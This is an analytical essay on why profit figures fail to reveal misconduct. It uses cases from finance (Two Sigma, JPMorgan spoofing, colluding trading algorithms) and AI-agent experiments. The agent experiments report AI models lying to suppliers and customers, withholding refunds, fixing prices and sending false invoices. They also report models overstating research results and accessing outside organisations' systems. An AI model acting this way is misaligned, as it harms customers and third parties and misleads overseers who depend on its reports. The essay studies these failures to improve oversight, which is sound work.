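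Across all the funds, the employee's changes to the models made roughly $235 million. A daily report would not include that number, because calculating it requires working out what the original models would have earned. No profit figure, however large or accurate, could show whether the employee was allowed to make the changes.

In September 2025 the authorities charged the former employee, Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu presented the models as producing unique forecasts when the changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. It alleges that, as a result, the firm traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

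Accurate profit figures can fail to show that the firm took more risk because one model copied another's forecast. As a simplified example, suppose one model predicts that a share will rise, and the firm buys $10 million of it. If a second model makes the same prediction for apparently independent reasons, the firm may sensibly increase its position to perhaps $15 million. But if the second model is just repeating the first, the firm has taken more risk without any new information. If the share then rises by 2%, the firm makes $300,000 instead of $200,000. The mark is correct and the profit is real, and attribution would put the profit down to a price move on a position that the model chose.

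Prosecutors say Wu did this for the pay, which came to about $23 million for 2022. Wu reported being paid $2.8 million the previous year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Wu had earlier denied responsibility for the losses, blaming the firm's weak controls and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. The charges are unproven, and Wu was a fugitive when the authorities announced them.

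The changes were possible because the models' parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves, were stored in a database where many employees could change them freely. Staff had warned about this since March 2019, more than two and a half years before the first of the 14 alterations, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and repaid the affected funds and accounts.

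The firm discovered the changes when it began monitoring the database. The daily results may already have looked odd enough for someone to notice, but the database gave a much clearer signal than profit could. A lost edge may take months to stand out from market noise, while a program that compared the parameters with their approved versions every night could report a difference by the next morning, whether the change had made money or lost it.

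This kind of process check, which inspects what someone did rather than the results, depends on the approved version being sound. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once released. If so, comparing live models with approved ones would have caught the later changes but not the misleading tests. To catch those, someone other than the modeler has to choose the test data and run the model on it before the firm commits any money.

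## Does profit reveal harm to anyone outside the firm?

A firm's profit and loss reveals harm to outsiders only if someone makes the firm pay for it, because the figure records only what the owner of the positions gained or lost. Some of the losses caused by Two Sigma's altered models were in funds the firm managed, so it could at least examine those accounts. When a trade harms a stranger on the other side, the firm's books show only the firm's gain.

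Somebody else's loss doesn't prove misconduct either. Suppose a trader buys a share at 50 in the morning and it closes at 51, so the seller has missed a gain of 1. This is ordinary trading if the trader had read the company's accounts more carefully, but fraud if the trader had spread a false rumour to get a low price. Attribution would show the same profit on a new trade in both cases.

Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can bring the harm into the accounts, but usually late. In purely financial terms, the expected cost of misconduct to the firm is

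expected cost = p × F / (1 + r)ᵗ

where p is the chance that someone catches it, F is what the firm then pays, t is the delay in years and r is the annual interest rate. Daily marking leaves this cost out, because no market prices the chance that a regulator will discover something only the trader knows. Firms normally record a cost for a legal claim once they think they will probably have to pay. Until then, the misconduct looks like success.

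### Spoofing at JPMorgan

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can trade against them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose buyers of gold futures are bidding $1,200.00 an ounce and sellers are asking $1,200.20. A trader who wants to sell 10 contracts of 100 ounces each could get $1,200.00 immediately. Instead, the trader offers the 10 contracts at $1,200.30 and enters orders to buy 300 contracts at $1,199.90, just below the best bid. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids, and one of them buys the 10 contracts at $1,200.30. The first trader then cancels the buy orders.

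The trick has earned 0.30 dollars an ounce on 1,000 ounces, or 300 dollars. The buyer has overpaid and will probably never know why, and profit attribution would show the gain as the result of a well-timed sale.

Traders at JPMorgan placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in futures on gold, silver, platinum, palladium and US government debt from at least 2008 through 2016, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2020). The heads of both trading desks took part. The bank admitted wrongdoing in a case that covered 15 traders (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020, *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*).

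JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million, which the CFTC divided into three parts:

| Part | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Compensates those who lost money | $311.7 million |
| Disgorgement | Takes away the gains | $172.0 million |
| Civil penalty | Punishes | $436.4 million |

If the restitution roughly measures other people's losses and the disgorgement roughly measures the bank's gains, others lost about $1.80 for every dollar the bank made. The bank's trading results would have included only its own gains.

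The settlement was a record for spoofing, but it was not necessarily large enough to make spoofing unprofitable on average. If a bank gains $172 million and pays $920 million when caught, spoofing is profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is below about 19%. If the bank pays eight years after the gain and the interest rate is 5%, that threshold rises to about 28%. The calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to the bank's reputation, which may be large. It also treats the bank as a single decision-maker, although a trader could collect several years of bonuses before the bank paid anything.

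The warnings that the CFTC lists were alerts from the bank's surveillance system, inquiries from the exchange operator CME and the CFTC itself, and a JPMorgan trader's internal allegation of misconduct. None was an unusual profit figure. The bank's brokerage arm failed to investigate properly or stop the spoofing. Some of the bank's early answers misled the CFTC's investigators, although it later cooperated. Two of the traders settled with the CFTC and agreed to cooperate.

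The London Whale's counterparties complained about JPMorgan's false marks because they could see that accepting the marks would cost them money. Victims of spoofing were much less able to complain. In the gold example, the buyer sees the price move by 30 cents and some orders disappear, both of which happen all day in an honest market. To find the pattern, someone has to compare a trader's cancelled orders with the same trader's completed trades on the other side.

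### Programs that learn not to compete

Spoofing requires intent to deceive, but trading programs can also harm other people without anyone intending it. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used simulations to show this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their model, a few speculators know what an asset is worth, while other investors trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total flow of orders, but not who sent them. When speculators buy more, they push the price up and earn less on each unit.

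A simplified example shows why they might prefer to hold back. Two speculators know that an asset is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price by 1:

| What they do | Units bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3.33 each | 6.67 | 11.1 each |
| Both hold back | 2.5 each | 5 | 12.5 each |
| One holds back, one cheats | 2.5 and 3.75 | 6.25 | 9.4 and 14.1 |

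Holding back raises both profits by an eighth. It also leaves the price halfway to the asset's true value instead of two-thirds of the way, so everyone else trades at a less accurate price.

Each would do better by cheating if they met only once. But if they meet repeatedly, and one act of cheating ends the cooperation for good, holding back is worthwhile as long as each values a dollar of profit next time at 53 cents or more today. Human cartels usually need some communication to arrange this. Dou, Goldstein and Ji asked whether programs could do it without communicating.

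They replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table estimating the present and future profit from each order size in each market situation. It usually chose the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often over time. After each trade, it adjusted the estimate for that order. The programs could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still earned more than competing speculators would.

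They did so in two ways, depending on the market. Where other investors added little noise and prices were not very efficient, the programs learned to punish cheating. They held back while the price moved as expected. When a move suggested that someone else had traded aggressively, they traded aggressively for a while too.

Where noise was high or prices were efficient, a program could not infer from the price that another had cheated, but the programs still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. When an aggressive order does badly by chance, the program lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops choosing it, so it rarely finds out that the estimate is too low. The program does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps choosing those orders and sees the results. All the programs share this bias, so they all trade too cautiously, which is profitable for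 the group. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity".

Prices became less informative and the market less liquid in both cases, while the programs' owners would have seen only healthy profits. To detect the problem, an owner would need to know what the program would have earned in a competitive market, which a profit report doesn't show. Competition law may not help much either, since it generally requires an agreement and there was none between these programs.

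The result is a reason to worry that this could happen in real markets, but it is not evidence that it does. The simulations use a few similar programs that learn over a very long time in a market whose rules never change. Real firms keep replacing their algorithms, and new competitors can enter when profits are high.

### A year with a vending machine

General AI agents can misbehave in more varied ways than a program that only chooses order sizes. The most detailed experiments on agents working for profit come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a vending machine in San Francisco for a year, all in simulation. The model searches for wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. A model that fails to pay the machine's $2 daily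 fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt.

According to the instructions, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year will count. This measure is cruder than mark-to-market profit because it excludes the value of unsold stock, and neither measure shows whether suppliers or customers were harmed. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, because competition lowers prices.

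Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged $8,017.59 when it ran the business alone. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then didn't pay it, reasoning that every dollar mattered. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, the model's review of its year listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, so money withheld from customers raised its score.

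Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it was an exclusive customer buying more than 500 units a month, when it had ordered from others. The supplier cut its prices by 40%. In the competitive version, the model organised a price-fixing cartel.

In May, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, two versions later, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception of the earlier kind, but the model still joined price-fixing agreements, although less often than its predecessors. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

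Most of the failures that Andon Labs describes in Opus 4.8 were due to incompetence rather than honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless membership, and it often left the machine mostly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, which may be partly due to honesty, since Opus 4.7 was willing to deceive.

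Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June, misbehaved and did badly. When run alone, it earned less than Opus 4.7, and in the competitive version it finished last, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It was the only one of the three that proposed fixing prices. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, then considered presenting it as "market stabilization" for plausible deniability.

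Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports a separate set of business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But it tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its emails as Opus 4.8 did, so the extra emails don't explain the whole difference.

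### Cartels that did not last

Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 when tested alone, the highest of any Claude model so far. In tests Andon Labs published in July, it also competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games. According to TechFeed, it broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. After dropping one agreement with Kimi K3, it didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also made up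 rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games.

Sol's best-known broken agreement shows why cheating paid. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol charged $2.14. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 30 and makes a profit of $19.50. Customers in this simulation nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so Sol could sell almost all 90 at $2.14 and make close to $57.60.

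A count of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm to customers. Breaking a promise to a rival is dishonest, but customers gain if the promise was to keep prices high. The profit figure doesn't show whether a model took money from customers through a cartel or from the cartel's other members.

### Similar balances, different conduct

Later models show even more clearly that the balance is a poor guide to conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports tests from September. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In the table below, the balances come from models running alone, while the evidence on price-fixing comes from competition:

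| Model | Average balance, alone | Conduct that Andon Labs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; did not fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others; fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; did not fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; rejected price-fixing |
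| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers; fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers; refused to fix prices |

The model with the highest balance never lied, so a high score doesn't require misconduct, and Fable 5's poor results show that misconduct doesn't guarantee one. The two lowest rows, for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, matter most for oversight. Their balances differed by about $500, well within the margin of error of more than $1,300 that Andon Labs gives for each. An owner who saw only those balances could not tell which model had cheated customers and organised a cartel.

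Some dishonest acts did raise the balance slightly. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and had asked for $1.00 and failed to get it. The new supplier matched the invented quote. On another occasion, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Differences in ordinary business skill between models were much larger than these gains, so comparing totals doesn't reveal them. Measuring the effect of dishonesty on profit would require running the same model with and without it.

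Andon Labs found the lies by reading the models' emails, notes and reasoning and comparing them with the prices paid. This process check worked whether or not a lie had made money, but it depends on having the records. Grok 4.7's habit of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers was easy to find because it had written the policy in its notes, but a model might not always write such things down.

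### Whether the vending machine tells us anything

One objection is that nobody in these experiments gets hurt, because the suppliers and customers are simulated. The models often seem to realise this. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Someone who robs a bank in a video game isn't necessarily likely to rob a real one, and perhaps the same is true of models. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish tests from real work as reliably as people distinguish games from life. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether the models would behave the same way in real work. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, so the setting may well affect how a model behaves.

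Critics can also point out that the models were doing what Andon Labs asked. The instructions made the bank balance the only measure of success and did not mention honesty. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests, the competitive version for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, also included a threat to shut down underperforming agents. Behaviour under such instructions is weak evidence of how a model would act if its owner had also told it to obey the law and treat customers fairly.

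This objection matters less for the comparison with trading, because a firm that judges an agent only by profit gives it roughly the instruction that Andon Labs gave. The experiments then show what the owner would miss, even if they exaggerate how often it would happen. The simulated year also ends before a regulator or court would probably act, much as JPMorgan's traders had years of results before the bank paid for them.

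### Real invoices

Two experiments used real money instead of a simulation but kept the instruction to make a profit. In one, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told it to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The models made no money and together spent about $360 on purchases. Running them cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800 more.

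They also sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the discussion site Hacker News and sent so many messages that one recipient complained publicly. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, for sending too many emails, so it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, billing strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices.

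Cash accounts would show that these businesses failed, but not that they had bothered people or tried to cheat them. Accounts that counted invoices as income when the model sent them could be worse, because they would show Qwen 3.8's false bills as $12,431 of sales. If a few recipients had paid by mistake, even the cash accounts would have shown better results.

Andon Labs ran a similar test from 30 November 2026 with stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

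All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, with an average loss per business of $89 for Astra, $203 for Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra came first without selling anything, mainly by spending little, while Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales. Andon Labs had to impose the rules on messages and refunds separately, since breaking them would probably have cost the businesses little or nothing within 77 hours.

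## Which tasks given to general AI agents lack a comparable signal?

Most work that people give to AI agents has no equivalent of a trading book's daily result. An agent that runs a vending machine has a bank balance, though the balance doesn't show how the agent treated its customers. An agent that rewrites a billing system, investigates a research question or answers questions about pensions produces nothing that its owner can total each day. Some tasks have other checks, and computer-checked proof has a better test of correctness than trading does. For much of the rest, serious damage can go unnoticed for months or years.

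### Deferred, diffuse and unpriced harm

Deferred harm is damage that becomes visible long after the action that caused it. Suppose an agent sets up a company's backups and makes a mistake that leaves the backup files unreadable. The system still reports a successful backup every night. The company discovers the problem fourteen months later, when a server fails and nobody can restore the data.

Diffuse harm is damage spread over many actions or people, with each share too small to stand out. If an agent writes slightly overlong internal notices for a company, each of 3,000 employees might lose a minute a day. Nobody would complain about a minute, but the total is 50 hours a day, or the working time of about six people.

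Unpriced harm is damage that appears in no account kept by the party overseeing the agent. An agent that plans delivery routes might save fuel by sending lorries down a residential street at five in the morning. The harm is immediate and concentrated on one street, where residents notice the lorries and lose sleep, but the delivery firm's accounts show only the saving on fuel. Zhu and Cai's review of research on AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), distinguishes whoever delegates a task from the people it affects. Those people may suffer the consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own ways to learn of a problem, contest it and obtain a remedy.

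A single task can cause harm that is deferred, diffuse and unpriced. Suppose a firm's agent advises 100,000 people on retirement saving and steers them towards a fund whose annual fees are 0.3 percentage points higher than an equivalent fund's. If each person has 20,000 dollars in the fund, each loses 60 dollars a year, and together they lose 6 million. Most of them won't look closely until they retire, and the loss appears in none of the firm's accounts.

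The savers couldn't detect it from their own results either. If the market typically moves a holding of that size by 2,000 dollars a year, the missing 60 dollars is 3% of the annual noise. By the formula for a strategy that has lost its edge, the shortfall would reach two standard errors after (2 / 0.03)² years, or about 4,400. Someone who compared the two funds' fees would find the problem in a minute, but they would need a reason to compare them.

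Trading can cause this kind of harm too, as JPMorgan's years of spoofing did.

### Five tasks compared

A daily trading result arrives promptly, in a common unit, belongs to a particular desk and rests on prices that the trader does not set. A firm can also close most positions if it dislikes the result. Other tasks have these properties to very different degrees:

| Task | Promptness | Common unit | Attribution | Independence from the agent | Reversibility |
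|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading liquid shares | Same day for losses, often years for skill | Money | Usually clear | High: the market sets the price | Usually, at the cost of selling |
| Formal proof | Seconds to hours | Valid or invalid, but no measure of value | Clear, down to the faulty step | High: a program checks the proof | Easy |
| Software changes | Minutes for tests, months for upkeep | None for quality | Partial, since changes interact | Mixed: the agent may write its own tests | Easy for code, hard for lost or leaked data |
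| Open-ended research | Days to years | None | Hard, since work builds on earlier ideas | Low unless others repeat or review it | Papers yes, wasted effort no |
| Advice to the public | Often years | None | Rarely clear | Low | Often impossible |

Advice to the public is the worst case. A user can rate an answer within seconds, but the rating mostly measures whether the answer was clear and pleasant, because people usually ask for advice on matters they can't judge themselves. By the time a saver retires with too little money, they will also have changed jobs, moved house and taken advice from other people, so nobody could say how much of the shortfall was due to one conversation with an agent.

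### Where the check is stricter than a market

In formal proof, a mathematician or an agent writes an argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from accepted rules and earlier results. The program can reject a thousand-page proof for one failed step without a human reading it. The result isn't subject to noise as trading profits are, so one run is enough. By contrast, a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 can lose its edge and keep trading for about 200 days before a CUSUM chart raises an alarm.

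The check confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written in the formal language, which may not be what the writer meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a carelessly written formula can turn a hard question into an easy one. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

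A proof checker also gives no measure of value, since it marks trivial and important theorems alike as valid. Daily profit is a better guide to what the work was worth to its owner, although it establishes skill less well than a checker establishes correctness.

The divide therefore isn't between finance and everything else, and it doesn't depend only on how capable the agent is. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account through the screen.

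### Twice as many changes, no more reversals

Software has some good, quick checks. Automated tests run in minutes and show whether the code works in the cases the tester thought to check. Companies also count how many changes developers make and how many are later undone, and these counts are perhaps the closest thing software has to a trader's daily result.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's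 output by about 46%, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

A public target gives developers a reason to inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, didn't rise either. By these figures, the company doubled its output with no loss of quality.

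But people were also checking less of the work. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This matters because a revert requires someone to find the problem. Roughly,

share reverted = share with a serious defect × chance that someone notices × chance that they undo the change instead of repairing it

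Suppose 4% of changes have a serious defect, people notice half of these defects, and they undo half of the changes in which they notice one. The company then reverts 1% of its changes. If the defect rate rises to 5% and people notice only 40% of the defects, the company still reverts 1%. The data don't show that this happened, but a flat revert rate can't rule it out. By contrast, a fall in the price of a share that a trader holds reduces the trader's marked result whether or not anyone looks for it.

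He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records of reported problems, they could not tell whether those fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but many defects take longer to surface.

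### From code to finished software

Counts of code changes also overstate how much finished software people get. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions ready for use) by only 30%.

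Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood notes in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 30% but still much larger.

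Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with one human stage, equal weights and both inputs starting at 1,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still review and release the software at the old pace. An owner who judged an agent by how much code it wrote could therefore see great progress while customers received little more than before.

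Releases are closer than commits to what a customer would pay for, but an insecure release counts the same as a safe one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as billing systems.

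### What happens to the code later

A few studies have begun to follow agents' code for months after developers accept it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they recorded whether a later change altered or removed it, and what that change was for. They also ran automated scanners to look for security weaknesses:

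| Measure | Agents' code compared with human code |
|---|---|
| Rate of later change of any kind | 11% higher, but statistically indistinguishable |
| Rate of corrective change | 49% higher |
| Lines altered by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0%, against 2.7% |
| Security warnings per line of source code | 14% higher |
| Severe security warnings per line of source code | 51% higher |

The overall rate of change showed no clear difference between agents' code and human code, but agents' code needed more corrections, amounting to about one extra line in every 75 over six months. This harm is both deferred and diffuse, and people did more than half of the bug fixing on agents' lines. The upkeep that agents' code needed, relative to human code, was also higher in projects that accepted more changes without review. This is only an association, but it suggests that the fall in human review at He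 and colleagues' company could matter later.

The plausible range for the extra corrections is wide, from 5% to 112%. Security scanners also raise false warnings. Some of the supposedly human code probably had unrecorded help from AI, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure the upkeep of agent-written code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, each defensible. Code from agents that developers supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the result depended on the statistical method. Its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when they treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for the tendency of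 lines in the same project to change together.

The stricter method is better because a change that deletes a thousand lines is closer to one decision than to a thousand pieces of evidence. Similarly, marking a trading book every second does not produce millions of independent tests of the trader's skill.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that the result for corrections depended on how the software identified bug fixes. Xia and Miller had checked their classifications against a person's on 100 changes and found very close agreement, so their result may well hold for their projects. But two banks would not disagree in this way about whether a listed share's price had fallen. Even a perfect measure of how long code survives would be ambiguous, since developers may leave code alone because it works well or because they are afraid to change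 it.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) took a more direct approach, testing how well four leading models could make a second change on top of an earlier one across four sets of tasks. The models more often did worse when an agent had written the earlier change, although the effect varied with the model and the type of task. Standard maintainability measures did not explain the difference well, and the clearest sign in the code was subtle drift in its behaviour. An owner who checked only the first task would have missed this problem, and one who rated the code with a standard tool might have missed it too. The study did not test whether human developers have the same difficulty.

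### Research that needs an expert to grade it

Some research at least produces a score. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips to invent a new way of training models, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

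Both models' write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly around the true value, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, even if the method is useless. Both models noted this in their reasoning and did it anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented methods based on existing work as new.

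This resembles the London Whale case, in which traders marked positions at the most favourable price within a range. Epoch AI could correct the figures because its researchers checked each result, but that checking takes much of the labour the agent was meant to save.

A later test shows how a good score can be credited to the wrong cause. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol and Fable 5, but its training data probably included the human method. The model built its entry from a partial copy of that method without saying so. Owen and Bye think the score came mostly from memory, so it is little evidence of whether the model can invent anything.

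Open-ended research usually has no agreed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a major conference.

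They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem they encountered. But they tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, abandoned those ideas too quickly, and presented weak negative results as important findings. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

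Kirgis and colleagues, unlike Epoch AI, found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents often replaced attractive claims with more modest ones, so a check for dishonesty would have passed both papers. The agents lacked judgement about which questions and experiments mattered, and it took people who had worked on the same problem for months to assess that properly.

Such grading is slow and expensive because it takes days of an expert's time, which is why the study covered only two papers. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Ordinary peer review is easier to obtain but very noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected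 about half of the accepted papers.

The AI reviewers also had problems. One tool recommended accepting early drafts that others had criticised heavily, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A reviewer built into the experiment never accepted a draft, and the experts agreed with it. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would accept a good one.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though these models are no longer the newest. Epoch AI could apply that standard because it already knew what good work on those tasks looked like. Many people who hire an agent won't know what good work looks like on the tasks they give it.

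### Four security incidents found months later

Serious harm can go unnoticed for a long time even when there is a complete record of an agent's actions. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model has to retrieve secret information from a target computer. In four incidents, all during exercises from the same outside partner, models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open.

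One incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The other three had happened by late July and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic found those three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and only then discovered the January incident.

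The January incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Each run in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the loss equation for a trading fault, the time to act no longer mattered because the time to notice was so long that the run had ended months earlier. The score for such an exercise would not have helped, since it depends on whether the model found the secret and does not record whose computers the model entered on the way.

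Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. If a person spent five minutes on each, the review would take about 380 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It may still have missed something, as the earlier search did, but it didn't depend on Anthropic knowing in advance which exercises had an internet connection.

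The harm in these incidents was delayed and fell on outsiders, whose losses don't appear in any of Anthropic's accounts. Only a few organisations were involved, so the harm wasn't diffuse. The evidence was hard to find because it came from seven runs among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

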